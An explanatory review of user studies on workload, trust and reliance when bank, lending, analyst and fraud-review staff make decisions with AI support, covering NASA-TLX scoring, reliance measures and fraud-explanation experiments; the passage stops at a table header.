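# Workload and trust in high-risk financial decisions supported by AI: findings from user studies

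## What workload, trust and reliance mean and how studies measure them

In many financial decisions, an AI model now scores a loan application, flags a payment or drafts an assessment of a company, and a person at the bank, lender or audit firm makes the final decision. Researchers use experiments and field data to study mostly how hard the work is for that person, and whether they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

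A fraud analyst at a bank might have 100 card payments to clear before the end of a shift. Each payment arrives with a risk score, which is a model's estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, and a recommendation to block or release it. Some also come with an explanation, usually a short list of the data items that affected the score most, such as an unfamiliar country or a new device. The analyst can accept the recommendation, override it or escalate the case to a senior colleague. Releasing a fraudulent payment loses money for the bank or its customer, while blocking a legitimate one can leave a customer unable to complete a purchase.

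Workload is the mental effort, time pressure and operating effort that the task demands of the analyst. It also includes frustration, meaning the irritation and discouragement the analyst feels while working. Trust is an attitude, the analyst's belief that the system will give good advice. Reliance is a behaviour, which researchers measure by whether the analyst's final decision follows the system's recommendation. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Reliance is appropriate when the analyst follows right recommendations and rejects wrong ones.

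Algorithm aversion and automation bias are possible causes of these errors. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, connects automation bias with over-reliance and algorithm aversion with a refusal to use the system. But counting errors cannot establish either cause. An analyst may reject good advice because they misread a payment, which is under-reliance without any aversion to machines. Automation bias can also occur without producing errors, for example when an analyst approves everything the system clears without checking it, on a day when the system makes no mistakes. To isolate aversion, a researcher has to give people identical advice under two labels, one human and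 one machine.

### Workload and the NASA-TLX

Studies usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to NASA, researchers have used it for work in aircraft cockpits, at command workstations and in process control, and a later study used it with investment analysts. After finishing a task, a person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure (called "temporal demand" on the form), performance, effort and frustration. Each scale on the paper form is a line with 21 marks. According to MeasuringU, a usability research firm, the score for a scale is the position of the chosen mark, from 1 to 21, minus one and then multiplied by five, which gives a number from 0 to 100.

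Suppose the fraud analyst rates mental demand 70, physical demand 10, time pressure 60, performance 40, effort 65 and frustration 55. The ratings add up to 300, and dividing by six gives an unweighted score of 50.

In the original procedure, set out in NASA's manual, each person also sees all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from zero to five. The overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15. If the analyst picked mental demand five times, time pressure four, effort three, frustration two, performance one and physical demand zero, the same six ratings would produce a score of about 62 instead of 50. The low rating for physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, would no longer lower the average.

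*Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes that most researchers now skip the weighting because it takes time and its benefit is unclear. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, used the questionnaire to measure the workload of filling it in. People who completed the full version, which includes the weighting, took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the short one, and rated their frustration with the form at 70, against 40. Weighting also raised the full-version group's average score for the underlying task from 52 to 65. Only 20 people completed the study, seven of them on the full version, so it shows how weighting can change a score but doesn't establish its typical effect. Hart reviewed 29 comparisons of the two versions, found the unweighted score sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally so,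 and concluded that researchers could use either.

The performance scale is known to be easy to misread because it runs from good to poor, while the other five run from low to high. The graphics-interface study *Just Like This* (2026) labels the ends 0 for perfect and 100 for failed, so a higher number means a heavier load on every scale. The analyst's 40 means "I did fairly well." An analyst with the same opinion who thought the scale ran the other way would mark 60, and the average would rise from 50 to 53 although the work had not changed. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found unusually scattered answers on this scale and suspect that its reversed direction was the cause. In a small study, a few such misreadings could produce or erase a difference between two tools.

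There are deeper doubts about what the score measures. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review of workload measurement in human–computer interaction, cites an earlier survey that counted 68 definitions of mental workload. Some define it by the task, some by the person's effort and some by the resulting performance. Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing the NASA-TLX with a newer workload questionnaire. They found little evidence that the two scores moved together, as they should if both measure the same thing. The NASA-TLX also meets only 38% of the checklist used by the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction (*NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, 2025).

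The questionnaire is still useful despite these problems, but they limit what can be concluded from a single score. MeasuringU points out that the index has no standard benchmarks, so a score of 50 does not by itself mean "medium workload". A study can reasonably report that the same kind of people, doing the same task, gave lower ratings with one tool than with another.

### Usability and trust questionnaires

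The System Usability Scale, a separate questionnaire John Brooke devised in the 1980s, measures how easy people find a tool to use. They rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5, alternating between favourable ("easy to use") and unfavourable ("unnecessarily complex"). A favourable statement scores the rating minus one, an unfavourable one scores five minus the rating, and the total is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100. Someone who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one scores 75. The score is not a percentage, and higher is better, unlike on the NASA-TLX. It doesn't measure the quality of the tool's advice, so a fraud tool could score well and still be wrong half the time.

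Trust questionnaires can be very short. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate three statements on a seven-point scale: that they could trust the AI tool, were confident in it and found it reliable. The answers summarize each participant's impression of the whole session but do not show whether they could tell the tool's good outputs from its bad ones. Studies have to examine participants' decisions to measure that.

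### Reliance in a yes-or-no decision

If the AI is right about 80 of the 100 payments in the queue, the analyst might follow 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Over-reliance is then 15 out of 20, or 75%, and under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Each decision has only two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. The analyst therefore makes 76 plus 5 correct decisions, an accuracy of 81%.

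The analyst agreed with the AI in 91 cases out of 100, and 81% accuracy looks respectable. But the AI alone would have scored 80%. All the analyst's work added one percentage point, and three quarters of the machine's errors went through. A second, imaginary analyst can reach the same accuracy by a very different route:

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right recommendations | 76 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
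| Follows wrong recommendations | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 71% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 25% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 17.5% |
| Final accuracy | 81% | 81% |

Which of the two analysts a bank should prefer depends on how much the errors cost. If the AI's mistakes are mostly large frauds it missed, the second analyst is worth far more to the bank, but neither accuracy nor agreement measures that difference.

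So far the calculation uses only final decisions, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. It cannot show whether the advice changed an analyst's decision or the analyst already agreed with it. Suppose the first analyst had judged all 100 payments alone before seeing any advice. In the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, the analyst had made the same mistake in ten and been right in the other ten, then switched to the AI's answer in five of those ten. The analyst still followed 15 wrong recommendations, as before, but the advice caused only five of the errors. In the 80 cases where the AI is right, the analyst had started out wrong in 16 and accepted the correction in 12 of those.

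Recording the first decision allows two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrected after good advice, here 12 of 16, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person kept despite bad advice, here 5 of 10, or 50%. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis use this approach.

Studies can use the same name for different measures. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis give a formula for over-reliance that counts only the cases where the advice turned a right first answer into a wrong one, and divides them by all cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For this analyst that is 5 out of 26, or 19%. Another definition gives an over-reliance rate of 75% for the same work, so comparing rates between two studies means little unless the denominators match.

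The finer measures need a two-step design, in which people decide, see the advice and then may revise their decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this design. An analyst who sees the score from the start never records a first decision without it. Committing to an answer first may also change how people treat the advice.

Several simpler behavioural measures appear alongside these:

- Decision time is how long each case takes.
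- The escalation rate is the share of cases that a person passes to someone else.
- The override rate is the share in which the final decision departs from the recommendation.
- The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. For the analyst above it is 17 of 26, or 65%.

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A loan officer who first puts the risk of default at 10%, sees a model's estimate of 20% and settles on 14% has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

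All of these measures show what people did with advice, but not whether they were right to do it. If overrides rise, reviewers may be catching more errors or rejecting more good recommendations, and researchers can tell which only by comparing the decisions with the true outcomes.

### Why low workload and high trust can mislead

The experiment by Irons and colleagues was not about finance, but it shows the problem unusually clearly. They had 162 members of the US public each judge 15 statements that an AI had supposedly extracted from popular-science articles. About 30% of the statements were wrong by design. One group checked the statements against the full article, another saw the three passages that a search algorithm had picked as most relevant, and the third read an explanation from a language model.

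The passages and the explanation lowered workload by almost the same amount compared with the full article. The average rating on four of the six NASA-TLX items, on a scale up to 20, was 11.6 with the article, 9.7 with the passages and 9.5 with the explanation. Correct judgments were also faster with both aids, taking an average of 33 seconds with the passages and 25 with the explanation, compared with 46 with the article. Overall accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. On these measures, the explanation looks like the best of the three.

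About 70% of the statements were right. The group with passages accepted 65% of all statements, and the group with explanations accepted 86.5%. If exactly 30% of the statements were wrong in each group, the published averages imply that people accepted roughly 60% of the wrong statements when they had an explanation, about 26% when they had the article and about 19% when they had the passages. By this estimate, the passages and explanations led to very different rates of over-reliance, despite nearly identical workload scores. People with passages did not have to search but still had to judge the statements themselves, whereas many people with explanations seem to have adopted the judgment they were given.

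The study design probably made the explanations look worse than they need be. The language model had instructions to justify each answer, but participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An explanation that set out both sides might do less harm, and people with money or a job at stake might check more carefully. Whatever the design, a low workload rating can mean either that a tool has removed pointless effort or that people have stopped making the effort that catches errors. Speed is ambiguous in the same way, and explanations that slow fraud reviewers down may be useful if the reviewers spend the extra seconds checking.

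Trust was a better guide to reliance in this experiment, but only a partial one. People who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its answers. The correlation was 0.57, so differences in trust account for about a third of the variation in acceptance. People trusted the explanations no more than they trusted the article or the passages, but they came to trust the AI more, even though they were supposed to be checking its answers. Measuring only trust in the explanations would have missed this increase.

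In a workplace, trust and reliance can also differ because a trust rating covers the system in general, while reliance varies from case to case. An analyst can think highly of a tool and rightly reject its verdict on one odd payment. Raees and Papangelis also note that someone may have to rely on a system they distrust. For example, an analyst with ten minutes to review the last 40 payments may follow a score they have no confidence in.

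### How the finance literature handles trust, and whom experiments test

Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance*, reviewed 114 publications from 2018 to 2025. They define trust as a belief, held under uncertainty, that the other party will act competently, with integrity and in keeping with its role. The other party can be the model, the bank that deploys it, the vendor that sold it or the whole arrangement around it, so two clients who give the same answer on a trust questionnaire may be rating different things. They distinguish trust from reliance, which they define as observable dependence on AI outputs, and from calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do.

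The studies that Mirabile and colleagues reviewed seldom measure workload, trust and reliance together. Surveys are the most common method, usually with statistical models that relate one set of questionnaire answers to another. Mirabile and colleagues read 30 of the most central papers in full, and few of these give direct evidence about decisions. Thirteen are reviews or mappings of other literature, eight are surveys and five are experiments. Some are barely about finance, including work on employee turnover and on blockchain records for organic food. The search also required a word such as "trust" or "distrust" and deliberately did not accept "reliance" or "automation bias" instead, so it could have missed an experiment that recorded only what loan officers did. The review therefore gives a fair picture of how finance researchers write about trust, but it is a weaker guide to how much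 they know about behaviour.

Mirabile and colleagues suggest that future studies track over- and under-reliance, the gap between confidence and accuracy, and how often people escalate or override. Drawing on the literature, they also hypothesize that higher trust leads to better decisions only if it matches the system's real competence, but they did not test this.

They give no count of studies with professional participants. Raees and Papangelis do give one for the 22 experiments, across all fields, that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and only two used people with expertise in the domain or in AI. About seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one. The tasks included loan approval and income prediction, but also identifying birds and solving mazes.

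Lay participants are cheap to recruit in large numbers (the average experiment had 309) and are the right people for studying how bank clients respond to advice, but they are poor substitutes for loan officers. A crowd worker judging a loan application can check the recommendation only against the data on the screen. A loan officer who has interviewed the borrower may also have soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to put into numbers, such as a sense of whether the business has a future. This information could lead the officer to catch an error that a lay participant could not see, or to override a correct recommendation.

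## Language-model assistants for investment analysts

Investment analysts study companies, forecast their earnings and advise on which shares to buy or sell. A language-model assistant finds figures in company filings, summarizes reports, drafts paragraphs and suggests arguments, and analysts use what they keep in a report or forecast. It seldom gives them a verdict that they can simply accept or reject. Letting a wrong figure through is over-reliance, just as releasing a fraudulent payment is, but it is much harder to count. Few studies have tried to count such errors, and several instead ask people what they think of the tool.

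### A discussion among artificial experts

*The Wisdom of Agent Crowds* (Yang et al., 2025) presents a system in which several language models, each playing an expert, discuss a financial question under the user's supervision. The design borrows from belief–desire–intention theory, which explains people's actions by what they believe, what they want and what they have decided to do. The system tries to identify the user's intention and plans the work around it.

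An analyst who wants to know whether a battery maker can hold its profit margins would work with the system in three stages. The analyst leads the first stage, defining the topic while the system helps turn it into a concrete plan and a preliminary analysis. The models lead the second stage, in which artificial experts exchange arguments while the analyst supervises. The analyst leads again in the third stage, producing and refining the output. An interactive helper called Cothinker prompts new ideas in the second stage and helps improve the result in the third.

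A discussion among several models produces a lot of text, so the system keeps a mind map and a structured summary that it updates as the discussion goes on. Yang and colleagues expect these to reduce mental load, which is plausible because the analyst no longer has to keep the whole exchange in memory. But an analyst who reads only the summary isn't checking the discussion itself, and is less likely to catch the mistake if the summary omits, for example, one expert's objection about raw material prices.

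### What the questionnaires can establish

Yang and colleagues evaluated the system with 58 usability questionnaires, 60 NASA-TLX questionnaires, and interviews with ten people. They conclude that usability is moderate and that users' feelings are mostly positive. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the system significantly improves decisions.

The text gives no average for any scale, so a reader can't check the word "moderate". The study also had no comparison group, so even a low NASA-TLX average would not have shown that the system lowered workload.

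The wording of the forms is also a problem. Before answering, respondents read in an introduction that the system reduces users' cognitive load through its summaries and thinking assistants. The usability form later asked them whether the mind map had reduced their cognitive load. People who have just read the expected answer are more likely to give it, especially if they want to be polite to the developers.

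Yang and colleagues' NASA-TLX form also departs from the standard one by asking whether respondents were satisfied with the system's performance instead of their own. A user who liked the software but wrote a poor analysis with it would give a good rating where the standard form calls for a bad one. The form also set no task. Respondents opened the system through a link and answered after using it, so one person may have rated an hour of analysis and another a few minutes of clicking around.

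The interviews are more informative, though some of the ten interviewees had only watched a demonstration. Slow responses frustrated people, and fear of data leaks limited their trust. Interviewees also wanted more stable performance and a more polished interface. Someone who has only watched a demonstration can reasonably worry about leaks of confidential documents, but knows much less about how frustrating slow responses are under a deadline.

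Yang and colleagues also asked five language models whether each interview passage expressed a positive or negative emotion, and computed a score from the words each model was most likely to produce next. They averaged the scores to cancel out the biases of individual models, but all five models derive from the Qwen family and may share biases that averaging doesn't remove. One model had additional training on comments from a Chinese stock forum, where it classified 85% of test comments correctly, but it may be less accurate on complaints about software, which are a different kind of text. A single score from positive to negative also can't distinguish an interviewee who likes the interface but fears leaks from one who is lukewarm about everything.

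The claim about more varied ideas has better support. Yang and colleagues grouped the models' ideas by similarity and calculated the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the ideas are spread. Entropy is zero if all the ideas fall into one group and two bits if they divide equally among four. The team's discussion method, Brainwrite, produced more diverse viewpoints by this measure. However, entropy does not measure whether the ideas are correct or how they affect the analyst who has to choose between them.

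The study supports the claim that such a system can be built and can generate varied arguments. It also identifies two complaints that developers should take seriously, but it provides no good evidence that the system reduces workload or improves decisions.

### How to test for a fall in workload

A proper test would not need many more participants. Each analyst would write two short investment notes on comparable companies, one with the full system and one with an ordinary chatbot that uses the same models and documents. Half would start with the system and half with the chatbot, since people become more practised and more tired as they go. After each note, they would fill in the standard NASA-TLX, with an introduction that makes no claims about the system's benefits. A third version of the task, with the system's summaries and mind map switched off, would show whether those features accounted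 for any difference.

If the gap between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 34 analysts for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 10 points, fewer than the 60 respondents Yang and colleagues had. The researchers should also plant a few errors in the artificial experts' arguments and count how many reach the finished notes, since workload may fall only because people check less.

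*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) comes closer to this design. It compares two assistants on an investment task and reports unweighted NASA-TLX scores for both. RecommendAI suggests trades, while ExtendAI responds to reasoning the participant has already written down. Participants started trading an average of 2.1 minutes after receiving RecommendAI's suggestions and 1.8 minutes after receiving ExtendAI's.

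In the RecommendAI condition, 45% of trades followed a suggestion from the assistant, while in the ExtendAI condition, 23% of trades differed from the participant's original plan. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that RecommendAI had twice the influence. Some people who followed RecommendAI might have made the same trade anyway, whereas the ExtendAI figure counts only trades that departed from a written plan. Having people write down a plan before using either assistant would solve this problem.

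In a comparison published in *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026), 48 professionals, 16 of them investment analysts, completed five financial analysis tasks with either FinVision, a language interface, or a traditional accounting platform that requires structured queries. The analysts took 38% less time with FinVision, and expert reviewers rated their output 0.31 standard deviations higher. Financial managers took 63% less time, perhaps because they had less practice with structured queries.

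These results are encouraging and are better evidence of efficiency than anything in the evaluation by Yang and colleagues. But the study measured satisfaction rather than workload or trust, and an average quality score can hide a rare, expensive mistake. The study also doesn't show how much of the saving would remain in a comparison with another modern chatbot.

### Highlighted sources and trust

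Many assistants for analysts use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. An analyst can check the answer against its source if the source is easy to find. Ravi and Sindhgatta (2025) tested ways to make this checking easier in a study of 50 financial professionals. The study, *Exploring Trust and Transparency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Domain Experts*, was published as an extended abstract at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction.

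The assistant gave a separate answer for each source and labelled its confidence low, medium or high. It could also link to the original document with the relevant text highlighted. Participants rated their trust on questionnaires before and after, and the researchers compared the ratings using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls. According to Ravi's summary of the study, confidence labels raised trust significantly when combined with highlighting (p = 0.0036) but not on their own (p = 0.080), and highlighting also improved participants' understanding (p = 0.0021).

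The reported tests don't quite support Ravi's conclusion that highlighting significantly outperformed confidence scores. One p-value fell below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the other narrowly missed it, which could happen even if the two designs differed little or not at all. Establishing a difference would require testing them directly against each other. The summary also gives p-values without the size of the changes. The trust result is for highlighting combined with labels, so highlighting alone might have done as well or worse.

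When asked about control over the tool, 27 of the 50 participants valued being able to branch off from a particular report and ask further questions. Feedback mechanisms were mentioned by 26, choosing which sources to use by 15, and personalization by eight. These counts add up to 76, so some participants must have mentioned more than one theme. The counts suggest a general wish to question and steer the tool, but a difference of one person is hardly enough to rank branching above feedback.

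The larger gap is that the reported results don't show whether participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested this, though not with finance professionals. They showed people pairs of answers, one objectively better, and asked which was more trustworthy, with and without explanations such as source attribution. Participants did not always trust the better answer more. The same method would work with 50 analysts and pairs of answers about company filings.

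Ravi describes highlighting as showing the sections the AI used, but the system picks them by semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning. A passage can closely match an answer without having influenced it. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) measures the influence of a single paragraph in a company filing by replacing it with neutral text of equal length and comparing the model's investment judgments. In a short filing, the paragraph made the main model tested 3.2 percentage points more likely to recommend selling. In full-length filings, the model's ability to retrieve the fact in the paragraph no longer corresponded to the fact's influence on its judgment.

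An analyst checking whether a company's debt is really $4 billion can look for the number in the passage the assistant highlights, so it hardly matters whether the model used that passage to produce its answer. It matters a great deal when the assistant recommends selling the shares, because the analyst might see a highlighted warning about the debt and assume the model had taken it into account.

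### Forecasts after a data platform added AI

*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) examines what working analysts published, whereas the evidence so far comes from people trying out tools for a study. In December 2023 the financial data company FactSet launched Mercury, an AI platform that answers questions in plain language, draws charts and assembles presentations. The paper's sample contains 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covered, from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages, between January 2022 and October 2024.

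The study compared changes in reports that cited FactSet with changes in reports that did not, using the second group to estimate what would have happened without the launch of FactSet's assistant. After the launch, the reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

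However, their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to those of other analysts. Suppose analysts covering a company miss its earnings per share by 10 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cents. An analyst who used to miss by 8 cents would now miss by about 8.8. The loss is modest for one forecast, but buyers of such a tool would expect accuracy to improve.

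The loss was concentrated among busy analysts, meaning those who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. For the others, the effect was mostly insignificant. Xue and colleagues argue that the platform made information easy to collect, but analysts still had to verify and combine it themselves. In support, they found that the FactSet reports contained more conflicting signals after the launch, and that reports with more of these signals had less accurate forecasts.

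They also trained a machine-learning model to forecast earnings from the signals in the reports, the companies' financial history and other analysts' recent forecasts. Its accuracy was no lower for the FactSet reports, which suggests that the information was still good and people had trouble using it. This evidence is not decisive, because the model might get most of its accuracy from the financial history and the other forecasts, in which case worse signals would barely reduce it. However, a separate test found that the signals in FactSet reports predicted later earnings just as well as before, which partly addresses this concern.

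Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not who used Mercury, and some analysts in the comparison group were probably using ChatGPT. They point out that both problems would tend to make the measured effect too small. Selection may also have biased the result, because the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, and the reports in that group may have changed in ways the statistical controls missed. They found no similar shift for reports citing rival data companies, which makes an industry-wide trend unlikely but doesn't rule out selection.

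By contrast, *AI-powered Analysts* finds that forecasts are more accurate at brokerages with greater AI integration, partly because AI reduces the effects of decision fatigue. *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (Christ, Kim and Yip, 2025) describes a study by Bertomeu and colleagues, which found that analysts who had been using ChatGPT made less accurate forecasts during Italy's month-long ban on it in 2023. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT takes over routine work and frees attention, while Mercury gives analysts more to read. This would explain the conflicting results, and it fits the pattern among busy analysts, but none of these studies asked analysts to rate their workload. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, so they should make fewer mistakes for analysts to catch. Even so, an analyst who covers 30 companies could still receive more good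 material than they can use.

Another concern is that an assistant may shift a forecast in a particular direction. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Dataconomy, 2025) describes an experiment in which executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then consulted either ChatGPT or their peers and revised their forecasts. Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT group was less accurate, but the experiment covered only one share over one month, and a stronger rally could have reversed that result. The difference in optimism is the safer finding because it did not depend on what the price did next.

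In *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), analyses by professional analysts changed participants' decisions more often than analyses by GPT-4 did. The participants, who had more than five years in the industry, made a decision from a neutral summary of a company's earnings call and could change it after reading an analysis. The researchers had selected texts likely to change a decision, whether or not they were accurate, so the experiment measures persuasion, not appropriate reliance. GPT-4 is also a poor guide to how persuasive current models are.

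### How much checking remains

Christ and colleagues surveyed 190 sell-side analysts, who work for brokerages and similar firms and publish research for investors. The most common benefit of AI they chose was lower workload or cost, chosen by 63 analysts, while only 17 chose better forecasts. Although 58% used AI at least "a little", average use was only 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. More than half (105) were concerned about accuracy or bias, and 85 about security, including the loss of proprietary information. In interviews, several analysts described the risk of uploading unpublished research to an outside company. This suggests that the fear of leaks in the study by Yang and colleagues was not just a reaction to that study's prototype.

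An analyst may believe that an assistant gives excellent answers and still refuse to show it a confidential document. Neither better accuracy nor source highlighting would do much to change that. Verification is a separate obstacle. In a survey of German investment professionals reported by Frankfurt Main Finance, 46% named the inadequate and often unverifiable quality of the data in large public models as the main barrier to using them.

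Even people who say they trust the tools often check them. *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster*, a survey by Hebbia, which sells AI to financial firms, found that about 62% of respondents said their firm fully or mostly trusted AI with complex tasks. Yet 59% verified or re-created its outputs by hand all or most of the time. A vendor's survey is weak evidence about the industry, but Hebbia had little reason to exaggerate the amount of checking.

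*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes the same change in junior jobs, from writing first drafts to checking facts and reconciling numbers in existing drafts. Whether this is less work depends on the draft. An analyst who saves an hour of writing and spends 20 minutes checking gains 40 minutes, but one who has to rebuild the spreadsheet to find out where a number came from may gain nothing. A workload questionnaire completed as soon as the draft appears would not measure the work of rebuilding.

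## Fraud analysts given risk scores and explanations

Fraud review suits this kind of research because most decisions can eventually be checked. Some weeks after an analyst approves a card payment, the merchant usually knows whether it was fraudulent. Two experiments with the same three professional analysts used records of these outcomes to test whether risk scores and explanations help. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) concluded that explanations made analysts more accurate than they were with a score alone. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) corrected the design, ran the experiment again and found no benefit from the explanations.

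### Which payments reach an analyst

Both experiments used purchases from a large online merchant. Its model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves purchases that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and automatically declines those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the ones in between, along with some that the merchant's own rules pick out.

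The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the device and browser, the location of the internet connection and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who does more research or contacts the customer.

The model can't clearly classify most of the purchases that reach an analyst as fraudulent or legitimate. A score of 560 isn't a recommendation to approve or decline, so neither experiment could measure over-reliance by counting how often analysts followed wrong advice. The experiments instead measured whether analysts made better or faster decisions.

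There is little public evidence on how much work alert review involves. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes per alert because its developers had no public source for the real figure. Its standard scenario has six analysts and enough alerts to occupy five. If the team shrinks to three, alerts arrive faster than the analysts can clear them, and some expire before anyone reaches them. The exact results depend on the six-minute assumption, but whatever the real figure, ten extra seconds per case may lead to a missed fraud when the queue is long, though they matter little when it is short.

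### How a list of features explains a score

Each explanation in both experiments listed the six data items, or features, that had affected the score most. Red items had raised the score and green items had lowered it. The researchers compared three common methods of producing such a list.

LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a purchase (5,000 in the 2021 experiment), runs the model on all of them and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. TreeInterpreter follows the purchase down each decision tree and attributes each change in estimated risk to the feature the tree used at that step.

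SHAP uses an idea from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Suppose a model gives the average purchase a risk score of 20. A new device alone raises the score to 30, a foreign address alone raises it to 40, and both together raise it to 70. The device adds 10 points if it is counted first and 30 if it is counted after the address, so SHAP credits it with the average, 20. The address adds 20 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted after the device, so SHAP credits it with 30. The two credits add up to 50, the difference between the score for a purchase with both features and the average score.

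Each method is a reasonable way to identify which features mattered, but the methods produce different lists. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of the features in their lists, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. An analyst could therefore see mostly different reasons for the same score, depending on which method the software used.

### The 2021 experiment

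The three analysts judged 1,300 purchases from the review band in three stages: 200 from the data alone, 200 with the score added, and 900 with both the score and an explanation (300 for each explanation method). They could only approve or decline each purchase. The researchers chose the purchases so that half were fraudulent.

With the data alone, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time and took an average of 59.5 seconds. Adding the score cut the average time to 44.6 seconds but lowered accuracy to 51.0%. With explanations as well, accuracy rose to between 56.5% and 59.7%, and average times were between 43 and 50 seconds. On these figures, explanations recovered at least half of the accuracy lost with the score, but the analysts were still most accurate with the data alone.

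The results from Jesus and colleagues were weak evidence for explanations even before anyone corrected the study's design. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not. Even the fall from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because the study's threshold was 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

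The half-fraud sample also makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so analysts who saw the score did barely better than chance. They classified about three quarters of the purchases as legitimate, which may be sensible in a job where most purchases are legitimate. But when half the purchases are fraudulent, an analyst who declines only a quarter of the sample must miss at least half of the frauds, however good their judgment.

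The analysts also rated the explanations and liked LIME's least, perhaps because its lists were repetitive. It used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of its lists. Yet LIME ranked second of the three in accuracy, and the analysts agreed with each other most often when they used it.

### What the 2022 experiment changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with the same merchant, model and analysts but used purchases the analysts had not seen before. They made several corrections:

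- The sample had the real fraud rate of 15%.
- Analysts could escalate a purchase. The researchers assumed that the senior analyst would then decide correctly, and added 600 seconds to the time for that purchase.
- Two new conditions served as placebos. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of an internet address.
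- Each of the seven conditions had 500 purchases.
- Analysts answered the same questions about their confidence and information in every condition, and gave interviews at the end.
- The main measure of correctness was money lost, not accuracy.

The placebo explanations matter because any list of reasons might make analysts slow down or feel better informed. If random features help analysts as much as SHAP explanations do, the benefit doesn't come from the content of the SHAP list.

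### Percent Dollar Regret

In an accuracy score, a wrongly declined $20 purchase counts the same as an approved $2,000 fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues devised Percent Dollar Regret, which measures the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

An approved legitimate purchase counts for four times its value: the sale itself, plus expected future business worth three times as much. A correctly declined fraud counts for nothing. An approved fraud costs three times its value, to cover the refund, the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. A wrongly declined purchase costs 0.8 times its value, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8). This gives:

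Percent Dollar Regret = (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of declined legitimate purchases) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

For ten purchases of $100 each, eight of them legitimate, perfect decisions would earn 8 × $400, or $3,200. An analyst who makes one mistake could either miss a fraud or wrongly block a sale, and accuracy would be 90% either way. Missing the fraud would lose $300, a regret of 9.4%, while blocking the sale would lose $80, a regret of 2.5%.

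With these weights, an analyst should decline a purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 21%. The weights came from data analysis and consulting the analysts. Other merchants would need different weights, but Amarasinghe and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they varied them.

### Accuracy rose but losses hardly changed

| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time | Percent Dollar Regret |
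|---|---|---|---|---|---|
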